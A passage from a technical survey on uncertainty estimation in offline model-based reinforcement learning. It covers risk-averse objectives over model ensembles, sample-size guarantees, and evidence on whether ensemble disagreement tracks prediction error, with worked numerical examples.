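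*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) gives a rule for calculating CVaR at any α. Each outcome, starting with the lowest, gets a weight of 1/(αK) until the weights add up to 1, and the last one may get only part of its share. For α = 0.3, A's lowest return gets a weight of 2/3 and the next gets 1/3, so its CVaR is about −0.3. With five models, the CVaR for any tail of 20% or less is the minimum return, so the worst 10%, 5% and 1% all give −4 for A and 4 for B.

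### What a short list misses

Suppose the K ensemble members are independent draws from the posterior, and a set of dangerous models has total posterior probability q. The probability that no member belongs to this set is (1 − q)ᴷ.

| Members | Miss a set with 5% probability | Miss a set with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 55% |
| 299 | almost never | just under 5% |

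The agent needs at least 59 members to bring the first figure below 5%.

A small ensemble can also exaggerate a danger. Suppose a policy returns −100 under 5% of plausible models and 10 under the rest, so its true average is 4.5. In 77% of cases, an ensemble of five contains no bad model, and both its average and its worst case are 10. In another 20%, it contains exactly one, and the average is −12. If the alternative is a certain return of 2, the risky policy is better on average, but an agent with one bad model among its five rejects it. An ensemble of this size usually leaves out the danger, and otherwise gives it at least four times its true probability.

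### A guarantee for independent draws

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach for control engineering in the mid-2000s. It puts an upper bound on the risk that remains after a designer has checked a finite number of cases. In the simplest version, the designer chooses a policy before drawing any models. If the policy's return is at least 4 on each of 59 independently drawn models, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the models on which its return is below 4 have a total probability of less than 5%.

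The guarantee is weaker if the designer optimizes the policy against the same list, because the policy can fit those particular models. For convex problems with d adjustable numbers, Calafiore and Campi showed that a further draw breaks the guarantee with an average probability of at most

d/(K + 1).

The argument starts with K + 1 draws and leaves one out at random. The solution for the other K can fail on the missing draw only if leaving it out changes the solution. In a convex problem with d variables, leaving out a draw changes the solution for at most d of the draws, and each draw is equally likely to be the missing one.

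For example, suppose a designer chooses the probability of following policy A rather than B to maximize the return guaranteed under every model. The problem has two adjustable numbers, that probability and the guaranteed return. With five models, the bound is 2/6, or 33%. It takes 39 models to reach 5%. This result doesn't apply to a neural network policy, which has thousands of adjustable weights and whose return is generally not a concave function of them.

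Trained ensembles also violate the assumption about the draws. Networks that start from independent random weights and train on the same data are independent draws, but from the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces, which need not match the posterior. At best, the guarantee would then cover the next network from the same procedure, not the real environment. If the data or the architecture gives every member the same error, a sixtieth network will probably have it too. Common practices break even this limited independence, as when Rigter and colleagues train seven models and keep the five with the lowest error on held-out data.

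### Hundreds of simulators

Independent draws are easy to obtain when a designer specifies the distribution in advance. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses a distribution over physics simulators whose settings include a robot's torso mass and the friction of the ground. In each round of training, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy for one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns.

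Because the algorithm keeps one simulator for the whole episode, it approximates CVaR over complete models. This is imperfect because a low return from a single episode may reflect bad luck rather than a difficult simulator. Training on only the worst episodes from the start was unstable, so the algorithm uses all episodes for the first 100 rounds.

The next table shows results for the one-legged hopper on a grid of simulator settings. The percentiles are calculated over this grid, not over new random draws.

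| Episodes used in training | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from one simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the simulators nearly doubled the average return. Training on the worst 10% then doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the average by only 5%. But the 5th percentile was still only about half the average, and training on the worst half didn't improve either percentile. A smaller tail also leaves fewer episodes for each update, 24 at 10% and 12 at 5%.

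Drawing more models from a wrong distribution doesn't correct it. To test the effect of a wrong distribution, Rajeswaran and colleagues gave every training simulator the same torso mass but varied the other settings. The policy still worked for a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass.

They also tried revising the distribution with data from the target environment, which was itself a simulator. Although the initial distribution gave the target's settings very low probability, the agent found a good policy after 11 episodes there. The method was less reliable when settings were sampled from a prior that gave the true ones very low probability, so in this experiment they sampled settings uniformly and then reweighted them.

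### The worst model at every step

An agent can instead look for the model that predicts the worst outcome separately at each step. Suppose two models disagree about which part of a route through the warehouse is blocked.

| | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Worst model at each step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The route is worth 5 under either model, so an agent that keeps one model per episode, as TS∞ does, prefers it to a guaranteed reward of 3. An agent that assumes the worst model at every step values the route at 0 and refuses it, although neither model predicts a total of 0. In general, adding up the lowest reward at each step can't give more than the lowest total that any single model predicts, and the gap can grow with the number of steps.

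Per-step methods are popular because they fit the Bellman equation, so the agent can compute a cautious value for each state from the cautious values of the next states. A policy that maximizes CVaR over whole episodes, by contrast, may have to remember how much reward it has already collected, because that determines whether a further loss would put the episode in the worst 10%. Rigter and colleagues also prefer per-step caution because it discourages the policy from leaving the region the data covers at any step and doesn't require long simulations, in which model errors accumulate.

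The 1R2R algorithm simulates one or five steps from a recorded state. At each step, it draws ten candidate next states from its ensemble of five models and ranks them by estimated value. It discards the best 1, 3 or 5 candidates (for α = 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5) and continues from a random one of the rest. The policy trains on equal amounts of real and simulated data.

The effects of these mild-looking settings multiply across steps. At α = 0.5, each step can double the probability of a bad outcome, so five steps can make a run of bad outcomes up to 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the models predict. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that such caution can become excessive and that the right level is hard to choose.

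Their theory shows how this resembles an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the value of the next state rises or falls at a constant rate c as the state changes, and the models' predictions are Gaussian. If σ_E is the standard deviation of their means and σ_A is the noise each predicts, CVaR subtracts

b|c|√(σ_E² + σ_A²)

from the average value, where b is about 0.20 for α = 0.9 and 0.80 for α = 0.5. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this amount depends on how much the differences between next states matter. If the models predict different positions for the robot but every position has the same value, c is zero and so is the penalty.

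Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on a currency-exchange task and a simulated HIV treatment. The table gives normalized returns, including the average over the worst 10% of runs.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| With one model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

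On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the return in the worst runs and lowered the average return by about a fifth. The ensemble made little difference, probably because most of the risk came from random exchange rates. On the HIV task, the ensemble seemed to help more, but the results without it varied widely.

These tests don't show whether five models can find the worst plausible environment. Each task had only one true environment, so the worst 10% of runs measured its randomness. Rigter and colleagues also chose the rollout length and α by running the policies in the real environment. When they kept 15 models instead of 5 for a walking robot subject to random pushes, results for the worst 10% of runs were mostly similar or slightly worse. Since 1R2R removes at most the best half of the candidates, it may gain little from a few additional rare, bad models.

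### A gradual form of pessimism

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) criticize objectives that rely on one pessimistic model in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*. Two policies can do equally well under that model but very differently under other plausible models. If the designer fixes the set of plausible models in advance, the worst case over that set can also be more pessimistic than intended.

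Their alternative starts with a belief over models. At every step, it draws N models from this belief, ranks them by the expected value of the next state, and uses the k-th worst. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling from a belief in which each model's probability is multiplied by a weight proportional to

F^(k−1) (1 − F)^(N−k),

where F is the probability of drawing a model with an equal or lower expected value (the formula assumes that the values vary continuously). The weight is largest when F = (k − 1)/(N − 1). With N = 10 and k = 2, for example, the models near the 11th percentile get the most weight, but the others still count.

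For a one-step decision, we can apply the method to policies A and B by drawing from the five models with replacement and keeping the lowest return.

| Models drawn | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

A is better with one draw, and B with two or more. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k, the estimated value never rises as N increases, so designers can adjust caution predictably. But if the belief consists of five trained networks, a hundred draws will only repeat those five. The method also draws new models at every step, so it can still combine incompatible models, as in the two-step example.

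In experiments on D4RL, the method clearly outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 18 datasets and was competitive on the rest, without separate tuning for each task. This is evidence that it learns good policies on these benchmarks, but average scores don't test how accurately it estimates rare losses.

### A separate minimum for every action

Ensembles of critics can also combine incompatible predictions. SAC-N, an offline method with many critics, uses the lowest estimate for each action. Suppose one critic values going left at 10 and going right at 0, while another gives the opposite values. Each critic would value a policy that chooses each direction half the time at 5. But the lowest estimate is 0 for each action, so SAC-N values the policy at 0.

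*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the critics' estimates to define a set of possible joint values for the actions. SAC-N corresponds to a box containing every combination of values between each action's lowest and highest estimates. The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the critics' estimates, excludes many of those combinations. The worst case in the hull is the lowest value that any single critic gives the whole policy, which is 5 in the example.

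The paper also tests an ellipsoid around the average estimates. Its worst case is the policy's average value across critics minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It therefore accounts for estimates that rise and fall together, as in the example, where the standard deviation is zero and the value is again 5. An ellipsoid that covers all the critics isn't always less pessimistic, because it can include values below every critic's estimate. The main version covers 90% of the critics and can leave out extreme ones, but with only five critics it has to include them all.

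The next table gives normalized returns for SAC-N's box, the convex hull and the 90% ellipsoid. Each figure is an average over data from three policies with different risk preferences. RiverSwim is a problem with a few states, and LunarLander is a simulated landing task.

| Task and amount of data | Box | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
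| RiverSwim, 1,000 transitions per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce. On RiverSwim with the smallest dataset, an ellipsoid covering all the critics scored 55, while one covering 90% of them scored 60. Ignoring a few extreme estimates can therefore improve average performance, but it also discards any evidence of a rare danger that those estimates might contain.

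### Changing the weights instead of guarding the tail

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that focusing on bad models makes agents too cautious to benefit from what the models have learned. Their algorithm, PSPO, averages over ten dynamics models but changes their weights during training. In their main objective, the agent draws a new model from the weighted ensemble at every step, as in TS1, although the algorithm also allows one model per episode.

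PSPO weights each model by how well it agrees with the current critic. For a batch of states and actions, PSPO compares the critic's values with the TD targets that the model predicts. The model's weight is proportional to exp(−βD), where D is the average squared difference and β controls how strongly PSPO favours agreement.

Suppose the critic values an action at 1, nine models give a target of 1, and the tenth gives 0. The tenth model's weight falls from 10% to about 4% with β = 1, and to less than 0.1% with β = 5. This suppresses a model whose prediction is wrong, but it would also suppress the only model that predicts a real danger. Lin and colleagues call the weights a generalized posterior. The weights depend on a critic that itself learns from the models, whereas an ordinary posterior would measure how well each model explains the recorded transitions.

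Lin and colleagues report that PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the method of Guo and colleagues, and had the best score on 13. They describe the difference in averages as statistically significant (p ≈ 0.029), but their test statistic gives that p-value only for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test gives about 0.06, so the evidence for a general advantage is modest.

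Equal weights lowered the scores by 2% to 68%, depending on the dataset. PSPO has no uncertainty penalty, but it keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data. Removing this constraint lowered the scores by 5% to 79%.

The weights often concentrate on a few models. Lin and colleagues measure this with an effective number of models, which is 10 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single model has all the weight. At the setting they recommend, the number ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 on three half-cheetah datasets and from 3.3 to 7.5 on three hopper datasets. So few effective models provide very little information about a 5% tail. The returns PSPO predicted during training were also consistently higher than the policy's actual returns, so a designer can't use them as a lower limit on performance.

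## How well does the spread of an ensemble track its true error?

Many of the methods in the last two sections work only if an ensemble's members disagree more where their predictions are worse. In a simulator, researchers can measure the actual error and check whether larger spreads go with larger errors, whether the spread matches the error in size, and whether it is large for inputs unlike the training data. An ensemble can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

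### Five predictions

Suppose an ensemble makes five predictions. The table shows their spread and two possible sets of errors.

| Prediction | Spread | Error, case A | Error, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

The spread ranks the errors perfectly in both cases, but in case A it is ten times too small. Suppose the right penalty equals the error, and the agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and the action in prediction 5, which has a predicted reward of 3. With a penalty weight of 1, the action scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the agent takes it. With a weight of 10, the action scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent refuses it. A weight of 10 corrects every penalty in case A because every spread there is too small by the same factor.

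In case B, no single weight corrects every prediction by the size of its error. Prediction 1 needs a weight of 10 and prediction 5 needs 50. A weight of 10 subtracts only 5 from prediction 5, whose error is 25, while a weight of 50 subtracts 5 from prediction 1, whose error is 1.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, so it is 1 in both cases. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 1 in case A and 0.98 in case B. Neither correlation would change if every spread were ten times larger, so neither measures calibration. Coverage, the share of errors smaller than one predicted standard deviation, does measure it. Coverage should be about 68% for Gaussian errors, but here it is zero.

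Whether calibration matters depends on how the agent uses the spread. If the agent discards the most uncertain tenth of simulated steps, the spread only has to rank the steps correctly by their true error, but if the agent subtracts a penalty based on the spread from the reward, the size of the spread also has to be accurate.

A model's predictions can be accurate even on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model trained to predict a robot's motion in corridors up to 20 metres long may also predict it well in a 50-metre corridor. If the ensemble's spread stays small there, it estimates the error correctly, even though it doesn't show that the corridor is unfamiliar.

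### Two tests of offline penalties

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several uncertainty penalties on the half-cheetah and hopper tasks. They trained ensembles of dynamics models on D4RL datasets and measured how well each penalty ranked next-state predictions by their squared error.

In their first test, they evaluated each ensemble on datasets that other policies had collected in the same environment. The second test used states that a policy reaches by exploiting the model's errors:

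1. Train policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations without a penalty.
2. Keep the five policies whose returns the model overestimates most.
3. Run these policies in the model and record each penalty at every step.
4. Load each simulated state and action into the real simulator, and compare its next state with the model's prediction.

The next table gives the rank correlations, averaged over datasets.

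| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
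| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties performed similarly, though the ensemble standard deviation did slightly better. The last two depend on the members' full probability distributions. To compute the variance of log-likelihoods, the agent draws a next state from one member and measures how much that state's log-likelihood varies across members. The leave-one-out divergence compares one member's Gaussian with a Gaussian that combines the others.

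Lu and colleagues note that likelihoods are notoriously sensitive. For example, if a member's prediction is off by 0.05, the squared-error term in its log-likelihood is 0.125 when its predicted standard deviation is 0.1, but 12.5 when it is 0.01. The result can therefore depend more on the predicted noise than on the members' disagreement. The two penalties were also designed for different settings, the first for a latent model with well-behaved dynamics and the second for online agents with much less data.

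On half-cheetah, every useful penalty ranked errors less well when policies had exploited the model. These policies were trained without a penalty. Training with one favours states where the model overestimates the reward but the ensemble members agree, so the correlation could be lower still in the states that a penalized policy visits.

### Large errors and distant states

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detect particular events. In one test, the events were the simulated transitions with the largest errors. In a separate test, they were the transitions farthest from the training data. The score in the next table is the probability that the ensemble standard deviation is higher for a random event than for a random non-event. Guessing would score 0.5.

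| Events | Largest errors | Farthest from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The spread was better at detecting large errors than at detecting distant states, although the gap was small for the most extreme 1%. Even with a score of 0.93, the spread raised many false alarms. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the transitions it flagged were among the 1% with the largest errors.

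Spread can be low far from the data for two reasons. Networks sometimes map very different inputs to similar internal features, which makes an unfamiliar state look familiar, but they can also generalize correctly. In these simulations, errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily as a rollout moved away from the data, and predictions could become accurate again after a spike. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may succeed partly because they can train on unfamiliar states whose dynamics the model predicts correctly. A penalty based only on distance from the data would discourage such training.

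### Retuning MOPO

These findings suggested that MOPO could use longer rollouts if the penalty was strong enough to catch the spikes. MOPO's original experiments used values of 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight and the rollout length. Lu and colleagues instead ran an automated search over settings for each of 12 D4RL datasets, allowing rollouts of up to 50 steps, up to 15 models and a choice of penalties. The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, and the improvement was statistically significant on nine datasets. On one hopper dataset, the search selected a penalty weight of 37 and 42-step rollouts, and the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3.

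A version better suited to offline use avoided a separate search for each dataset by always using the ensemble standard deviation and 20-step rollouts, and by adjusting the penalty weight automatically during training. It averaged 49.0, achieving about half of the full gain.

The search chose the ensemble's standard deviation or variance on nine of the 12 datasets. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the two rank predictions almost identically. Yet the variance brought large gains on half-cheetah, and no setting that used it did well on hopper. The two measures differ much as cases A and B do, because squaring preserves the order but changes how much more a bad prediction is penalized than a mediocre one. A good rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a penalty will work.

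### A walking robot

Li and colleagues, whose walking policies for the ANYmal D robot appeared in the section on penalties, claim that their ensemble's disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error". They support this with a plot but no correlation coefficient. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the claim using the released model and 20 non-overlapping 400-step trajectories from ten recorded episodes.

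The released code penalizes the standard deviation of the five members' mean predictions, although the paper's formula uses the variance. The first author confirmed to Singh that the standard deviation was intended.

The disagreement ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the length of the method's simulated rollouts. Errors grow as a forecast continues, so part of this correlation could arise merely because disagreement grows too. Singh therefore compared disagreement with the step number, and disagreement ranked errors better at every forecast length from 8 steps upwards. Singh also trained ensembles to test this on episodes that the models had not seen, and disagreement again did better.

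Another alternative that takes no extra computation is the size of the change the model predicts at each step, since fast movements may be harder to forecast. On 70 shorter stretches of data, the correlation with true error was 0.28 higher for disagreement than for this signal. The test Singh had committed to in advance, which used Pearson's correlation on whole trajectories, was inconclusive.

Error might also correlate with disagreement because some trajectories are harder than others. Over 368 steps, the Pearson correlation between disagreement and error was 0.605. It fell to 0.596 after Singh removed the linear effect of the step number, and to 0.419 in a stricter check that held both the trajectory and the step constant. Differences between trajectories and steps explain part of the correlation, but not all of it.

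The spread was far too small. The next table shows how much larger it would have to be for 68% of errors to fall within one standard deviation.

| Length of forecast | Necessary multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 6.6 |
| 100 steps | 31 |
| 368 steps | 42 |

Without rescaling, coverage over the first 100 steps was only 4.6%, partly because the released code averages the members' predictions at each step and feeds the average back to all of them. Suppose one member predicts that the robot drifts 0.1 metres to the left at each step, and another predicts 0.1 metres to the right. They are 2 metres apart after ten steps if each continues from its own predictions, but never more than 0.2 metres apart if both continue from the average. When Singh let each member continue separately, coverage rose to 33%, still less than half of what it should be.

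The penalty may still be right despite the growing multiplier, because MOPO's theory requires a penalty for the error the model makes in one step from each simulated state. The total error after 100 steps also includes all the earlier mistakes, which a one-step spread isn't meant to measure. The multipliers do show that the disagreement isn't a margin of error for the robot's state after 100 steps. The shortfall at one step matters more for the penalty, but a larger penalty weight can correct the shortfall if it is similar in every state.

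Singh also rescaled the spread separately for each forecast length. With multipliers fitted on nine episodes, roughly the 68% expected for Gaussian errors fell within one standard deviation on the tenth. But only 84% of errors over 100 steps fell within two standard deviations, compared with the expected 95%, so very large errors were still too common. For models tested on unseen episodes, coverage within one standard deviation was close to 68% overall, but the rescaling often failed on individual episodes.

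The released model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is even less reliable. Li and colleagues interpret its low value as a sign that the environment has little randomness. But the code trains each member by drawing a sample from its predicted Gaussian and penalizing the sample's squared error. If the mean is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the correct answer is y, the expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ².

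This loss is always smallest when σ = 0, however noisy the environment is. Singh confirmed the problem using artificial data, where the estimated noise ended up 22 times below the true level. The loss that PETS uses avoids this because it also penalizes variances that are too small. The policy's penalty uses only the ensemble's disagreement, so the underestimated noise doesn't affect it directly.

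These results cover one robot, one gait and a small dataset, and nobody recorded whether the released model had trained on the same episodes. Singh also didn't train any policies, so the effect of the poor calibration on the robot's behaviour is unknown.

### Models that learn from images

Ensemble disagreement ranks errors less dependably in models that predict image features than in models that predict a robot's joint positions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors that shared one fixed image encoder and differed in their starting weights. On an image-based version of half-cheetah, the rank correlation between their disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 for actions from the task policy. For random actions it was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. In a further test, the ranking also got worse as either the starting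 situation or the later actions moved away from the policy's data.

One possible remedy is to add a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis gave this distance and the disagreement equal weight, which raised the rank correlation by 0.024 for the original five predictors. The same formula made ranking slightly worse in two other model families.

| Held-out models | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Both |
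|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

As in the tests by Lu and colleagues, distance from the data was a poor proxy for error. The results cover only one task and one way of combining the two measures, so another combination might still help.

A model's error in predicting image features can also differ greatly from its error in something the task depends on. In LeWorldModel, the predicted effect of an action on the features as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that encoded the robot's speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was about twice as large as it should have been. Ensemble disagreement might therefore rank errors in the features much better than errors in the speed.

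*Biased Dreams* examines disagreement during a long simulation. The study tested the kind of latent model Dreamer uses in four control tasks, and measured disagreement with five extra networks. It measured physical error by decoding body positions from the latent states and comparing them with the simulator's positions after the same actions.

Disagreement among the five networks was high when a simulation started from an unfamiliar state, but it soon fell to the level of a familiar start, even as the error in the body positions kept growing. The researchers suggest that the latent model pulls trajectories towards states that are common in its training data. Suppose the real robot has fallen over, but the simulation drifts back to ordinary running. All five networks can predict running, so their predictions agree even though the simulation no longer matches the real robot.

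Disagreement may have fallen partly because the researchers picked the states with the highest disagreement as unfamiliar starts, so some decline was likely anyway. That choice can't explain the results for familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, probably because the most common states in its data came from successful behaviour. A penalty based on this disagreement would do little to correct this overestimate.

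### Value ensembles

A Q-function's error is harder to measure than that of a dynamics model, which can be checked with one step in a simulator. Checking a Q-function requires the true value of an action, which is the average return over complete episodes that start with it. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 episodes still has a standard error of 1, and checking 1,000 actions this way takes 100,000 episodes. The true values also change whenever the policy does. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoided the changing values in their cartpole test by evaluating a fixed policy, but much of the evidence on value ensembles is indirect.

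Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, provide a favourable example. Their algorithm, CBOP, estimates the value of an action in several ways. It can use the Q-functions immediately, or first simulate one or more steps with the dynamics models and use the Q-functions only for what follows. Sampling from both ensembles gives each estimate a mean μ_h and a standard deviation σ_h, where h is the number of simulated steps. CBOP treats the estimates as independent Gaussian observations of the true value, which gives a posterior with

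mean μ = Σ(μ_h/σ_h²) / Σ(1/σ_h²) and variance σ² = 1 / Σ(1/σ_h²).

It then trains the Q-functions on a cautious target, μ − ψσ, where ψ sets the amount of caution. Suppose the immediate estimate is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimate after five simulated steps is 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The second estimate gets a weight of 0.8, and the posterior has a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. With ψ = 2, the target is 5.0.

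CBOP's weights depend only on the relative sizes of the standard deviations, but how conservative its target is depends on their absolute size. If both standard deviations were ten times too small, the weights would stay the same, but the target would rise to 6.6. A larger ψ could correct this, as a larger penalty weight does in case A.

The posterior can also be too narrow because the formula treats the estimates as independent, but they come from the same models and Q-functions and can share errors. If two estimates have standard deviations of 1 and exactly the same error, combining them doesn't reduce that error, yet the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71. The posterior also describes the policy's value in the learned model, so even a perfectly calibrated posterior could miss the real value if the model is wrong.

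Despite these approximations, the cautious target worked well in practice. On a hopper dataset of random actions, it kept the value estimates stable, whereas they diverged without it. Jeong and colleagues report that CBOP outperformed MOPO by 116% and MOReL by 23% across D4RL, with the best results at the time on 11 of 18 datasets. Some of its lead over MOPO may reflect MOPO's settings, since Lu and colleagues nearly doubled MOPO's score by retuning it. The high returns show that the spread helped decide which estimates to trust and limit overestimation, but not that the posterior's width matched the actual errors.

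### Why the correlations differ

The next table compares some of the rank correlations from these studies, which range from 0.03 to 0.90.

| Study | Inputs | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | recorded walking, forecasts up to 100 steps | accumulated error in the robot's state | 0.90 |
| Lu and colleagues | half-cheetah, other policies' data | one-step error in the state | 0.82 |
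| Lu and colleagues | half-cheetah, exploited model | one-step error in the state | 0.61 |
| Vakalis | half-cheetah images, task policy's actions | image features | 0.68 |
| Vakalis | half-cheetah images, random actions | image features | 0.03 |

A correlation between an ensemble's spread and its true error on one set of inputs may not hold on another. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a study, where the models and the measure of error stay the same. In one comparison, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the inputs came from policies that had exploited the model. In another, it fell from 0.68 to 0.03 when random actions replaced the policy's.

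Mixing easy and hard cases can also raise the correlation between spread and error. Suppose five easy predictions have the five smallest spreads and errors, and five hard ones have the five largest, but spread and error are uncorrelated within each group. The rank correlation over all ten is still 0.76. Singh combined early and late steps of each forecast, which probably inflated the correlation of 0.90, as the lower correlation in the stricter check suggests.

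The choice of error measure can change the result even with the same models and data. On half-cheetah data from other policies, the ensemble standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the squared error, but 0.93 with the negative log-likelihood of the true next state. The second measure depends partly on the noise that the members predict, which the ensemble standard deviation also includes, so this shared noise explains some of the higher correlation.

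The studies differ in several of these ways at once, and in their tasks and network designs. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap between the walking robot and the image-based models comes from using images.

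## What happens when all members are wrong in the same way?

Ensemble members that make the same mistake agree with each other, so their spread stays small despite the error. The spread can correlate well with error over thousands of typical inputs even if all the members are badly wrong about a few of them. Those few matter most to an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value, because overestimating an action makes the agent more likely to pick it.

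### The error that the spread leaves out

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between an ensemble's error and its spread. Let y be the true value at one input, fᵢ the prediction of member i, and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

The second part is the same for every member. Squaring both sides and averaging over the members removes the cross term, because the deviations fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero. Rearranging gives

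(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. Since a squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. But it can be large even when the ambiguity is small, because adding 5 to every prediction changes the error but not the variance.

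Krogh and Vedelsby valued the ambiguity partly because anyone can compute it without knowing the true answer, but for the same reason it can't reveal a shared error. They used it to choose new training examples, each time picking the input with the largest ambiguity from 800 random ones. Five small networks learned a square wave better this way than from random examples. But the method won't select an input where all the networks make the same error.

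### Two actions

Suppose action A is worth 2, and three members value it at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Action B is worth 0, but the members value it at 4.9, 5 and 5.1.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average squared error | 0.167 | 25.007 |
| Variance of their predictions | 0.167 | 0.007 |
| Squared error of the average prediction | 0 | 25 |

The variance accounts for all of the members' error on A but only about 0.03% of it on B. A cautious agent that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average prediction gets the following scores.

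| Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 4.92 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 4.67 | 4.31 |
| 10 | −2.08 | 4.18 | 6.27 |

The agent prefers B at every penalty weight, and a heavier penalty widens B's lead because the members disagree more about A. Using the lowest prediction doesn't help either, since it is 1.5 for A and 4.9 for B.

An agent that can still interact with its environment, unlike an offline agent, would correct its estimate of B by trying it. A shared underestimate is harder to correct, even with interaction. If the members value an action at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 when it is worth 5, none of these estimates gives the agent a reason to try it.

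### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose one action in 1,000 is like B, and the ensemble correctly values all the others at 2 or less. An agent that picks an action at random will almost never pick one like B. But an agent that compares 2,500 independent candidates, the number PETS scored in its search test, has a 92% chance of including at least one like B, and if it does, it will choose one.

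A penalty can make this less likely. If it rules out nine in ten of the overvalued actions because the members disagree enough about them, only one action in 10,000 remains a problem, and the chance falls to 22%. The chance returns to 92% if the agent compares 25,000 candidates. Training a policy is also a search, since each update moves the policy towards actions with a higher penalized value. The same problem affects language models trained against learned reward models.

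### A log with something missing

Members usually learn from the same data, so they can all miss the same fact. Suppose the operator of the old warehouse robot sent it through the door only when a colleague radioed that the passage was clear, which happened on one day in five. The log doesn't include the radio messages. In every logged trip through the door, the robot reached the dock in two steps, so every member estimates the door's value as 0.9.

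A new robot that opens the door every day finds the passage blocked on four days out of five, so the door is worth only about 0.61 on average, less than the corridor's 0.66. Logging more trips in the same way would bring the members closer together but leave the error of about 0.3 unchanged. The statistical bootstrap can't help, because no resample contains a trip into a blocked passage. Even an exact posterior would have the same error if its models left out the reason for the operator's choices.

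### Straight lines beyond the data

Members with the same architecture can also extrapolate in the same way. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Far enough from the data in any direction, each unit stays either on or off, so the network's output changes linearly along that direction.

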